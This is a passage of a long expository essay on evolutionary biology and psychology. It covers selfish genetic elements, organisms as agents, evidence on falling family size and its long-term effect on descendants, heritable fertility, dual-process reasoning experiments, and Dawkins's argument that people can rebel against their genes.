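Scott and West also found that selection favours selfish elements with larger effects, which makes them more likely to be suppressed. The majority of genes generally prevailed over small groups of genes, regardless of genome size or mutation rate. They concluded that conflict within the genome will often have little effect on the individual, even where the potential for conflict is large.

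Models of this kind describe tendencies, which have exceptions. The review *Ancient gene drives* discusses selfish elements that have neither taken over nor disappeared and may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, note that biologists once thought selfish elements were oddities but now find them across the tree of life.

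An animal that tried to copy "its genes" would therefore have an ambiguous aim, because what is best for the t-haplotype is not best for the rest of its genes. Tooby and Cosmides inferred in 1990 that, strictly speaking, fitness cannot be a property of an individual. The ambiguity is usually small in practice, because most genes reach the next generation by the same route. The claim that the pill works against a woman's genes, for example, is true of nearly all of them.

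### When biologists may treat something as an agent

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asked when it is legitimate to describe evolution in terms of agents and their goals. He separated two habits that biologists often mix. Sometimes they treat an evolved thing, usually an organism, as an agent with a goal such as reproducing, and sometimes they treat natural selection as an agent that chooses among designs. Tooby and Cosmides had complained that people move from the second habit to the first when they speak loosely of maximum fitness as the goal of evolution and then assume that organisms must have that goal too.

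Okasha thought that treating organisms as agents can be useful, but only if their traits work towards a common goal, a condition he called *unity of purpose*. Similarly, a person's actions must be fairly consistent before we can explain them by her beliefs and desires. He regarded organisms as the clearest biological examples of this unity, ahead of genes and groups. If Scott and West are right, organisms have it partly because selfish genetic elements are suppressed. A male mouse with the t-haplotype has less of it, because his sperm production benefits a small part of his genome to the detriment of the rest. To understand his sperm, it helps more to ask what would benefit the t-haplotype than what would benefit the mouse.

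Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, defended the language of agents and goals in response to Okasha's book, much as Dawkins had defended personifying genes. He added that people who fail to solve a logical problem can often solve it once it is restated in terms of agents with goals. This is a good reason to use the method, but it is not evidence that a moth has a goal. *Concepts of Agency in Biology* (Okasha 2023) states that treating organisms "as if" they were agents leaves open whether they really have the attributes of agency.

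### What theory leaves open

Even the claim that organisms behave *as if* they maximized inclusive fitness has weaker mathematical support than many biologists suppose. According to Paternotte (2020), work on kin selection has produced many successful analyses but no general justification for the claim. Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness rises, but only under restrictive assumptions, and a rising average need not reach a maximum. Tooby and Cosmides's argument does not need the as-if claim, since a cue-following mechanism can spread as long as it does better than its rivals.

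Their argument implies that behaviour may go wrong when conditions change, but not how often it will or how much this will reduce the spread of the genes. The value of *p* in the town could have been 0.4 or 0.8, and only measurement could show which. The same is true of modern family size. A theorist can explain why people might have fewer children than would best spread their genes, but could also have explained larger families if food and medicine had led to them.

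Theory also cannot settle how much freedom people have to choose. *The Evolution of Human Behavior* quotes a passage in which Alexander urged scientists to find out what human genes "have been up to", so that people could deliberately decide how far to go along with them. He evidently saw no contradiction in expecting people to maximize their fitness and also to stop if they chose. Tooby and Cosmides were more doubtful that planning could free anyone from the past. They proposed that emotions determine which of a person's mechanisms take priority. For example, a hungry person forgets about food when a predator appears. If so, a person who resists one desire may only be acting on another. Their theory does not predict how often deliberate reasoning can change the outcome, but psychologists can test that by experiment.

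## What birth records show about people who have few children

In a note to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that people rebel against their genes in a small way every time they use contraception. But contraception can also help a couple pass on their genes, if spacing births lets more of their children survive or if a small, well-provided family leaves more descendants in the long run.

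### The fall in family size

Demographers call the change from large families to small ones the *demographic transition*. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes it as a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, which in most of Europe lasted from the late nineteenth century until about 1970. People then began to postpone their first child, in some countries until about age 30, and the average often fell below two children per family. In Finland, the average fell from 5.53 children in the 1760s to 2.15 by the 1970s, according to *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition*.

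Birth counts exaggerate the fall in family size, because many children used to die young. If, for illustration, two in five Finnish children of the 1760s died before adulthood, 5.53 births produced about 3.3 adults. That is still well above the later figure of 2.15, even though the later parents were much richer. Biologists find this puzzling because animals with more food usually raise more young.

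For recent years, statisticians usually give the *total fertility rate*, which is the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rate at each age applied throughout her life. A population with few early deaths needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. In 2025 the rate was about 2.2 worldwide, 1.6 in the United States, 1.4 in Sweden and 0.8 in South Korea. The rate can drop temporarily when women postpone births, so completed family size is better evidence of how many children people have over their lives.

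### Status, sex and children

The demographer Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reviewed evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success or measured ability generally had fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and Vining pointed out that sociobiologists cited these generations most often. If people used their advantages to spread their genes, those with the most advantages should have the most children, and Vining called the discrepancy the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology.

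Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that in 1990, American women aged 35 to 44 who had not finished high school had an average of 2.77 children, compared with 1.95 for those with bachelor's degrees and 1.43 for those with graduate degrees. Some of this difference may come from the effect of childbearing on education, since a woman who has a baby at 17 may leave school because of it. The pattern isn't universal. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that wealth often goes with more children in small-scale societies, while many studies of people who depend on markets find that it goes with fewer children or find no link.

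The anthropologist Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, studied how status relates to having children, using data on sex and fatherhood from a representative sample of men in Quebec. High-status men had no more children than other men. Pérusse then estimated how many children each man might have fathered without contraception, based on how often he had sex. Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in these estimates.

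A man's number of partners can matter in an estimate of this kind, even when the total amount of sex is the same. As a simplified example, suppose each act of sex has a 3 per cent chance of leading to conception, and at most one conception is counted per partner. If a man has sex fifty times with one woman, the expected number of conceptions is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.78. If he has sex ten times with each of five women, it is 5 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰), or about 1.31.

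Pérusse concluded that status would still bring men more children without contraception and monogamy. This goes a little too far, because people's sex lives would have been different without contraception. Women in particular would have had more reason to refuse casual partners. His data also depend on men's reports about themselves. But the results fit Tooby and Cosmides's description of people as adaptation-executers. The men were still pursuing status and sex, which used to lead to children, and nothing in the results suggests that they were resisting either desire.

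### Grandchildren in New Mexico

Vining and Pérusse counted children, so their results don't rule out small families catching up later. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested this in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where they held short interviews with 7,107 men and longer ones with 1,325 between 1990 and 1993 (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*).

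A man with two children can have as many grandchildren as a man with six only if his children have, on average, three times as many children each. Kaplan's team found nothing close to this among men in Albuquerque. In their results, published in 1995, the men with the most grandchildren had more than twelve children, whereas the most common family size was two. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but they did not have fewer children themselves.

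Few men have more than twelve children, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Kaplan's team regarded their sample as representative of the city's men, but Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, described it as an opportunistic sample of men at service stations. Goodman's team had much better records and could follow families for longer.

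### Four generations in Sweden

Goodman and colleagues began with every live birth at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Excluding emigrants and people they could not trace left 13,672 men and women, about 96 per cent of the original births. They used Swedish registers to identify these people's descendants up to the end of 2009, by which time some had great-great-grandchildren.

People in the cohort had an average of 1.7 children, while their parents had an average of 3.2. Because everyone's parents had at least one child, the fair comparison is with the cohort members who had children, who averaged 2.3.

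The researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given his or her age, sex and existing family. They did this instead of just counting descendants because a great-granddaughter of 5 can expect more future children than a grandson of 50. They multiplied each estimate by the fraction of genes the descendant was expected to share with the original person, then added up the results. A grandchild is expected to share a quarter, so one who could expect 1.2 more children added 0.3 to the total.

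This total rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children and did not level off even for the largest families. If small families were an advantage in the long run, it should have been highest for people with a moderate number of children. The total had a correlation of 0.84 with a person's number of children and 0.97 with their number of grandchildren. The family size that would have left the most descendants was far above the actual average.

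People who grew up with at most one sibling got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes. These effects were strongest in families that were already well off, and they persisted more weakly among great-grandchildren. Parents who limited their family size therefore helped their descendants succeed socially and economically, but this success did not lead to more descendants.

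In this cohort, people from high-status homes had slightly more children than others, mainly because fewer of the men stayed childless. This finding may not contradict Vining, because people born between 1915 and 1929 had many of their children in the period he had identified as an exception.

Goodman and colleagues observed families rather than experimenting on them, so people who had six children may also have been healthier or more happily married than people who had one. Kaplan and Lancaster mention a study in the Gambia in which women with more haemoglobin, a sign of better health, had their babies closer together and also lost fewer of them. In many other species, parents with more young also seem to raise them more successfully, but the relationship reverses when an experimenter changes the number of young. So an average Swedish couple might have gained less from extra children than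 the straight line suggests. Still, unmeasured differences between parents would have to be enormous to hide a true optimum near two children.

The Swedish totals also leave out help to relatives. A childless woman could in principle make up for having no children by helping her siblings have more. She is half as closely related to a niece or nephew as to her own child, so by Hamilton's rule her help would have to produce more than two extra nieces or nephews for every child she gave up. Very few aunts could have done this, since the average person had 1.7 children.

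A tendency to have fewer children and devote more to each may have helped spread people's genes in earlier centuries, even though it now reduces the number of descendants. In *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp studied the genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries. They used the time between a couple's marriage and first birth as a sign of how easily the couple conceived. Because this interval depends partly on chance, using it reduces the bias from hidden differences between families. The most fertile couples had more children, but moderately fertile couples had more descendants after four generations. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) found that women in pre-industrial Finland faced a trade-off between how many children they had and how well those children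 survived and reproduced.

### Why people have fewer children

The simplest evolutionary explanation for the fall in births is that people inherited a desire for sex, and contraception separated sex from pregnancy. Colleran (2016) notes in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that many evolutionary psychologists favour this kind of explanation but have done almost no theoretical work on it.

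This explanation fits Pérusse's results, but the timing of the fertility decline counts against it. Fertility began to fall in France around 1800, and in most of the rest of Europe the decline was under way between 1880 and 1920. The pill did not go on sale until 1960. Before then, many couples relied on withdrawal or abstinence, giving up some sexual pleasure to avoid having another child. A desire for sex can't explain that, so these couples must also have had some reason to want fewer children.

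Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the reason was parents' investment in each child. Among hunter-gatherers, nearly all wealth is food, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily, so wealth leads to more children without any plan. Her body has no comparable response to land or money. People also evolved to invest more in teaching a child when skills bring larger rewards. A boy in a foraging band can learn only so much about hunting, but parents in a modern economy can nearly always buy more education. They may therefore keep investing more in each child long after this has stopped increasing the number of their descendants. Similar behaviour may be much older than modern schooling. Kaplan and Lancaster cite evidence that men in herding societies marry fewer wives than they could afford, in order to leave more to each child.

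Other researchers agree that parents are investing in fewer children but think this benefits their genes, because rich and well-educated lineages will eventually have more descendants or be less likely to die out. The Swedish records are strong evidence against this view, at least for the period they cover. The benefit could still come after a future catastrophe that only rich families survive, but Colleran reports that theorists have found it very hard to construct a model in which lineages with few, late births gain this advantage.

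Other explanations are cultural. People tend to copy those who are successful, and in modern societies people often become successful partly by putting off having children, so those who imitate them may also copy their small families. Another proposal is that relatives encourage one another to have children more than friends and colleagues do, so births fall when people move away from their relatives.

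The spread of television in Brazil helps separate culture from investment, because it changed the examples people saw but left the cost of children largely unchanged. The Globo network reached different parts of the country at different times, and most women in its soap operas had one child or none. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that women had fewer children in areas that received the network. Schools and wages had not changed when the signal arrived, so investment alone is unlikely to explain the result. But television also shows viewers expensive things they could buy if they had fewer children, so it may have affected more than their idea of a normal family.

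Deliberate choice is compatible with all of these explanations, though it is often listed as a rival to them. Kaplan and colleagues think modern parents consciously decide how many children they can afford. A couple may choose to have two children because of university fees or because all their friends have two.

Some people have fewer children than they wanted. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the average number of children per family falls below two mainly because educated people spend years training and looking for a suitable partner, and by then some can no longer conceive. A couple who wanted three children and had one have left fewer copies of their genes, but not because they overruled a desire for children.

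### Whether small families are a rebellion

The records support half of what Dawkins said about contraception. In the populations that researchers have followed for long enough, people who limit their families leave fewer descendants, and most of them limit their families on purpose. But people cannot knowingly defy their genes without knowing something about them, and biologists did not have the word "gene" until 1909. By then fertility had been falling for a century in France and for decades in much of Europe, so the people responsible for most of that decline cannot have been thinking about genes.

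People today give reasons that are just as remote from biology. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans under 50 who had no children and did not expect to have any. Asked for their major reasons, 57 per cent said they just didn't want children, and 44 per cent said they wanted to focus on other things, such as a career. Pew did not offer defying natural selection as an answer, but few people would probably have chosen it.

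A few people do know what their genes were selected for and decide against it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1997 that he was childless by choice, and that if his genes didn't like it "they can go jump in the lake". But he preferred to spend his time on research, teaching, friends and students, and someone who knew no biology could have the same reasons. His knowledge of evolution may have made no difference to how many children he had. Birth records would look the same either way, so small families are only weak evidence that people make this kind of decision.

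### Whether selection will raise fertility again

If some people have fewer children partly because of their genes, those genes should become rarer. Biologists use the *breeder's equation* to estimate the speed of such changes. In this equation, the change in a trait per generation equals its heritability multiplied by the strength of selection. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from the added-up effects of their genes, in the conditions they live in.

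When the trait is family size itself, the strength of selection always equals the variance of family size divided by the mean. Suppose one woman has one child and another has three, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. One of the four children comes from a family of one and the other three from a family of three, so the average child comes from a family of (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5. The strength of selection is the difference between this and the women's average of 2, which is 0.5.

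*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* gives real figures for a group of Chilean women past childbearing age. They had an average of 2.665 children, with a standard deviation of 1.361. If heritability is 0.3, and selection acts as strongly on fathers as on mothers, then

**response = 0.3 × (1.361² ÷ 2.665) ≈ 0.21**

If nothing else changes, the next generation should therefore have about 0.2 more children per woman. But much else has changed in Chile, where the total fertility rate has fallen to about one child per woman. Selection may well have been raising family size while schools, jobs and contraception lowered it several times as fast.

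Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added heritable fertility to the United Nations' population forecasts. According to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, they used a heritability of 0.3 and found that world fertility would start to rise again in about 2060 and reach 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability. The forecast assumes that the present decline in fertility soon stops near replacement level. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* calls the idea highly plausible but warns that the paper depends on strong assumptions.

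In *Fertility is going to go up*, Collins (2013) presented a paper with Oliver Richards proposing that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad recovery. The fertility rate was then about 1.9 children per woman in both Sweden and the United States, but it has since dropped to about 1.4 in Sweden and 1.6 in the United States. The drop shows that a change in how people live can easily hide the effects of selection for a long time. It doesn't refute their theory of selection, because a dozen years is only half a generation.

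Geneticists can look for selection more directly with *polygenic scores*, which add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) compared 33 such scores with family size in 409,629 British people of European ancestry. Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children, in both generations studied. The pattern was strongest among poorer people, younger parents, people with more sexual partners and people who did not live with a partner, but it was reversed among older parents.

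Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with economics. A woman who could earn a lot loses more income when she stays at home with a baby, which gives her a reason to have fewer children. But she can also afford more, and which effect is stronger depends on her circumstances. If they are right, the variants are becoming rarer because of how labour markets work, and different wages or childcare could change the direction of selection. The selection is also slow. Augustine Kong and colleagues estimated in 2017 that it was lowering the average polygenic score for education in Iceland by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade.

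The recent paper *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection for earlier births was generally strongest among the least educated parents and weakest among the most educated. Among women with only primary education, those who had their first child one standard deviation later than average had fewer children, by about 30 per cent of the average family size. Such differences in family size will change gene frequencies only to the extent that the timing of births is heritable.

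Selection of this kind could raise fertility without making people want children more, for example by leading them to start families earlier or take less care with contraception. It could also favour a stronger desire for babies. Contraception would do little to frustrate that desire, because people generally have to have a baby to satisfy it.

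## Laboratory evidence that reasoning can override evolved responses

Birth records show how many children a couple had but not how they decided. To test whether reasoning can block an automatic response, psychologists give people problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

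Stanovich's case for rebellion depends on his view that, when people get such problems right, a slow process blocks the answer that a fast one produced. He thinks people can use the same ability to put their own goals before those of their genes.

### Fast and slow processing

Psychologists call theories of this kind *dual-process theories*. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West called the automatic processes System 1 and the analytic ones System 2. Stanovich also called the automatic processes TASS. Early accounts listed many differences between the two systems, such as speed, effort and awareness. In the interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich reduces these to one defining feature for each system. System 1 processes are autonomous. For example, a literate adult can't look at a short word in her own language without reading it.

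System 2 can *decouple*, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone does this, because he still knows it is a banana. Planning requires the same ability. Stanovich thinks decoupling evolved to take effort because losing touch with their real surroundings too easily would have been dangerous for our ancestors.

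In 2000, Stanovich and West proposed that System 1 closely tracks what helped genes reproduce, while System 2 mainly pursues the interests of the whole person. This fits the image of the leash, since a fixed response reflects what helped genes in the situations it evolved for, while an analytic system can work towards whatever the person wants. They expected the two systems to agree nearly all the time.

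Over and Evans (2001) discussed the claim about System 2 in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*. The claim raises a puzzle because System 2 also evolved, and selection would hardly have favoured an ability that used up resources and worked against the genes responsible for it. One possible answer is that people who were good at getting what they wanted usually had more surviving children, as long as they wanted things like food, safety and sex. System 2 could then have spread because it helped people get what they wanted, and could have kept doing so after contraception broke the link with having more children.

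### Four problems with a tempting answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman invented a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. In their 1983 study, 85 per cent of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who answer automatically judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds like a feminist but not much like a bank teller.

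The British psychologist Peter Wason's *selection task* uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. Participants decide which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Most choose the A and the 3, or only the A, perhaps because they automatically pick symbols that the rule mentions. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while no letter on the back of the 3 could. Typically, fewer than one person in ten gets this right.

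*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if all mammals walk and whales are mammals, then whales walk, but people often reject this inference because they know that whales swim. They also tend to accept the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water, which is invalid because things that aren't flowers, such as cows, also need water.

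For the last problem, West and Stanovich asked students how they would bet on 60 rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, if they won a dollar for each correct prediction. Many said they would predict red on two thirds of the rolls, because that is how often it comes up. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. The proportion of rolls that a matcher gets right is, on average,

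**(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9**

so she wins about $33. Someone who *maximizes*, by predicting red every time, is right on two thirds of the rolls and wins about $40.

Stanovich and West compared American students' answers with their scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, which they used to measure cognitive ability. The standard deviation of total scores in these groups was roughly 100 points.

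| Problem | Students who gave the analytic answer | Their lead in mean SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | 29 of 150 | 82 points |
| Cards, rule about travel destinations | 17 of 214 | 83 points |
| Cards, rule about the drinking age | 143 of 215 | 36 points |
| Cards, rule about approving large sales | 127 of 214 | 9 points (may be chance) |
| Die, maximizers and matchers only | 150 of 318 | 54 points |

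Performance on arguments that set logic against belief correlated with SAT scores at 0.47 in one experiment and 0.41 in a larger one. In the first experiment, SAT scores accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in performance, so other influences, such as how willing people are to think further, could account for much of the rest.

Stanovich and West argued that ability makes a large difference only when the two systems favour different answers. To make sure that everyone drinking beer is over 21, one has to check the ages of the beer drinkers and the drinks of the people under 21. This seems obvious to most people, so the less able students often got it right too.

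The results for the die are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. Maximizers had taken about as much mathematics as matchers. In a second study, with 715 students, over 70 per cent of the matchers agreed at least slightly that each roll was unrelated to the ones before. They apparently had the knowledge they needed to maximize but didn't apply it. Ability wasn't the only influence here either, since men maximized more often than women even after West and Stanovich controlled for SAT scores.

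### Sound answers to other questions

Some researchers drew bleak conclusions from experiments like these. *Ending the Rationality Wars* quotes the opinion that humans are "a species that is uniformly probability-blind" and describes evolutionary psychologists as among the most energetic opponents of this view. These opponents included Cosmides and Tooby, and the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer sided with them on this question.

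They argued that people reason badly about probabilities because their ancestors never met information in that form. A forager could remember that 5 of the last 20 hunts in a valley had succeeded, but nobody told her that the next one had a 0.25 chance of success. When researchers describe 100 women like Linda and ask how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the mistake. Stanovich and West confirmed this, and also found that with this wording the difference in ability between people who made the mistake and people who avoided it shrank or vanished.

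In 1996 Cosmides and Tooby reported a similar effect with a medical problem. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, one will test positive because of the disease and about 50 will without it, so a person who tests positive has about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or just under 2 per cent. About one person in eight got this right with the original wording, but about three in four did when the problem gave counts of people.

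Cosmides explained the drinking-age result by proposing that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. In experiments published in 1989, she reversed the wording of rules about exchange so that the logically correct pair of cards differed from the pair that would expose cheats. Most participants chose the pair that would expose cheats, so it is unlikely that a familiar setting had simply made them more logical.

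The usual choice on the original card task, the A and the 3, may be a sensible answer to a different question. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people treat the task as an investigation of how the world generally works. Someone who wants to know whether a red mushroom makes people ill would do well to question those who ate it (the A card) and those who are ill (the 3 card). Questioning all the healthy people would be a waste of time, because nearly all of them will have eaten something else.

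Probability matching can also make sense when animals compete for food. Suppose one patch provides 70 seeds an hour and another provides 30. If ten birds all feed at the richer patch, they get 7 seeds each, and a bird that left for the other patch would get 30. If seven feed at the richer patch and three at the poorer one, each gets 10 and none would gain by moving. A population of birds that each spent 70 per cent of their time at the richer patch would share the food in much the same way. But a student guessing whether a die will land on red has no competitors, and so has no such reason to match.

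DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, added that evolved reasoning should have built-in biases, because its function was to be adaptive rather than logical. If a snake bite is 1,000 times as harmful as jumping away from a stick, an animal is better off jumping whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000. An animal that follows this rule will nearly always be wrong about the snake, but it will do better than one that waits until a snake is probable.

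In *Adaptationism*, Cosmides and Tooby (2021) make the most general objection. They accept that formal methods are useful for modern purposes such as science and understanding markets, but argue that nothing justifies using these methods as the standard for human rationality.

### The reply from Stanovich and West

Stanovich and West accepted that the common answers may come from mechanisms that helped people's ancestors reproduce, but replied that this doesn't make the answers good for the person giving them now. The student with the die wants money, and matching wins less of it, even if it benefits birds. In the subtitle of their chapter *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals* (2003), they accused evolutionary psychology of misconceiving human rationality.

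Stanovich and West also argued that researchers could not dismiss the tasks as artificial, because modern life often requires people to set context aside. A patient may receive a test result as a percentage and have nobody to restate it as a count. Stanovich and West gave the example of a gifted musician who moves from school to university. Her confidence was justified at school, but at university she is among many other talented musicians and will overrate her prospects unless she stops to adjust her confidence.

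These are good replies. Cosmides and Tooby should have little trouble with the first, since they describe organisms as adaptation-executers, whose mechanisms can go wrong in new conditions.

Stanovich and West's argument from ability is weaker. They reasoned that people who understand a problem better should be more likely to accept the right answer. If the common answer to the Linda problem were right, students with higher SAT scores should have given it more often, but they gave it less often. However, the SAT, like the Linda problem, requires test-takers to set aside the usual context of a problem. Students who are good at one such test may be good at another, and this wouldn't tell us which answer is better for them outside an exam.

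The argument also fits poorly with the results from a version of the medical problem. Students who answered less than 10 per cent, which Stanovich and West counted as correct, had lower ability than those who answered over 90 per cent. Stanovich and West suggested that the low answer might not be appropriate there. But the problem said that the patient had been chosen at random, so an answer of just under 2 per cent follows by arithmetic. When they later removed the confusing term "false positive rate", the pattern partly reversed. Wording can evidently mislead able students too, so their answers are an unreliable guide to what is rational.

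### Correct answers that come first

All these studies compared people who had already answered, so they can't show that those who were right had first thought of a wrong answer and blocked it. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested this by asking for two answers to each problem, one at once and another after as much thought as the participant wanted. If correct reasoning depends on overriding a wrong first response, people whose second answer is right should usually have got the first one wrong.

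Bago and De Neys used arguments like the one about roses, and problems about which group a person probably belongs to. In one, a study includes 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and the participant learns that one person, picked at random, is strong. The description suggests a boxer, but an engineer is more likely because there are so many more of them. In one experiment, they only told participants to answer quickly. In others, they added a strict deadline, a second task that occupied working memory, or both. They based the deadline on how long other people took just to read the problems, which was under three seconds on average.

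Correct first answers were common in all four experiments. People gave them quickly and with high confidence, even when the description or their beliefs suggested a different answer. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports that later studies found the same with other problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. People who finally give the correct answer to that problem, 5 cents, have often said it from the start. He also cites a large study in which limits on deliberation lowered accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, from 62 to 52 per cent.

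Probability matching may not fit the override account. In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) cite earlier experiments in which people maximized more when a second task occupied their verbal working memory. If maximizing required effortful override, distraction should have made it less common. Gaissmaier and Schooler describe matching as a by-product of looking for patterns, which people do even in random sequences, so on this view matching sometimes results from too much thought. The distracted participants presumably stopped looking for patterns and chose the more common outcome.

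De Neys points out another problem with the idea that System 2 steps in when System 1 makes a mistake. People can't notice that the fast answer conflicts with the right one unless they already have the right one, but System 2 is supposed to start working that out only after they notice the conflict. This problem disappears if System 1 produces both answers, because the clash between them can prompt further thought. That would also explain why people who give the tempting answer tend to be slower and less confident than they are on similar problems without a conflict.

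None of this rules out override. De Neys accepts that people sometimes correct a wrong first answer after thinking, though he finds that this is the exception. He also admits that no deadline can guarantee that a participant did not deliberate.

Stanovich thinks many of the criticisms target early, crude versions of dual-process theory. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he explains that people can practise a rule of logic or probability until it becomes automatic, and that it can then override a tempting answer immediately. He thinks later developments in the theory leave the main arguments of *The Robot's Rebellion* unchanged.

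His explanation of the fast correct answers is plausible, but it weakens the connection between System 1 and genes. A statistician who sees at once that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller is relying on her education. If System 1 contains lessons from school as well as evolved responses, an automatic answer may not serve anyone's genes, and a person who overrides it may only be resisting a habit. Stanovich himself says that memes also pursue their goals from within System 1.

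### From puzzles to reproduction

Answers to these tasks have almost no effect on reproduction. A student who ranks the statements about Linda correctly has at most blocked a way of thinking that once helped people to reproduce, such as judging by resemblance. Stanovich and West called it a conjecture that the two systems conflict on these problems because one serves genes and the other serves the person. Differences in SAT scores can't test that conjecture, because they would look much the same even if the automatic answers had never helped anyone to reproduce.

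Experiments on sharing money come a little closer to a real conflict of interests. In the studies De Neys reviews, participants choose whether to keep money or benefit strangers they will never identify or meet again. By Hamilton's rule, giving to an unrelated stranger who can't return the favour doesn't help spread the giver's genes. One analysis of many such experiments found that limiting deliberation, or encouraging intuition, increased generous choices by about 3 percentage points. The effect is small, and other researchers have not always found it. If it is real, reasoning makes people slightly more selfish in this situation, so it isn't leading them to rebel against their genes.

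A laboratory test of rebellion would need a response that still increases reproduction, and participants who feel it and reason their way out of it. A couple may do this when they long for a third child, work out what it would mean for their lives and decide against it. The experiments make it more believable that people can do this, because they show that a first response doesn't always prevail. But someone who says that the ball costs 10 cents will usually agree that she was wrong once somebody adds up the prices, and no similar calculation can show the couple whether the longing or the decision was the mistake.

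## Philosophical arguments over whether people can and should defy their genes

A couple who want a third child but decide not to have one may well leave fewer copies of their genes. People disagree about whether the couple have defied their genes and whether they had good reason to. Much of the debate responds to the end of *Memes*, the last chapter in the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins 1976). Dawkins wrote there that people have the power to turn against both the genes that built them and the culture that educated them, and he closed the book with the sentence "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators."

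### Foresight and the case for defiance

Dawkins thought people could rebel because they have conscious foresight, which genes and memes lack. His example was a "conspiracy of doves", which depends on a model from earlier in the book. In contests over food, animals called hawks fight until one is badly hurt, while doves only threaten, and run from a hawk. Winning is worth 50 points and an injury costs 100, where points stand for reproductive success. Two doves also lose 10 points each in the time they spend staring at each other. On average, then, a hawk scores −25 against another hawk and 50 against a dove, while a dove scores nothing against a hawk and 15 against another dove. If *h* is the share of hawks in the population, the two types do equally well when

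**50(1 − h) − 25h = 15(1 − h)**

which gives h = 7/12 and an average score of 6.25. Selection tends to keep the population there. The animals would average 15 if they were all doves, but a single hawk among them would score 50 every time, and its kind would spread. People can see this coming, agree to behave like doves and punish anyone who cheats.

This is a strange example of rebellion, because everybody who keeps to the agreement has more offspring than before. Foresight has helped them reproduce more successfully than selection alone could. Dawkins also suggested that people might cultivate pure, disinterested altruism, and in 1989 he added contraception, which is a much better example of rebellion.

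The chapter also explains why he wanted people to rebel against memes. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but a priest can pass on the ideal of celibacy to boys who are not his sons. If marriage would leave him less time to influence them, staying unmarried may help the ideal spread. Such a priest acts against his genes, but perhaps only because he accepted an idea that is good at spreading.

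No single author sets out the whole case for defying one's genes. The strongest version combines points from Dawkins, Williams and Stanovich:

1. Genes affect behaviour by influencing how a brain develops, and other influences can outweigh that effect.
2. A person can foresee where an evolved desire is likely to lead, ask whether she wants to act on it, and sometimes act on her answer.
3. The decision is then her own, even though genes and culture produced the abilities and values she used to reach it.
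4. The fact that an act would spread her genes does not, by itself, give her a reason to do it.
5. Some of her other values do give her reasons.

It follows that when an evolved desire conflicts with those values, she can sometimes act against the desire and may have good reason to. Laboratory experiments on override give some support to premise 2, at least for puzzles. Most of the critics attack one of the other premises, or argue that Dawkins is not entitled to assume it.

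### Determinism and dualism

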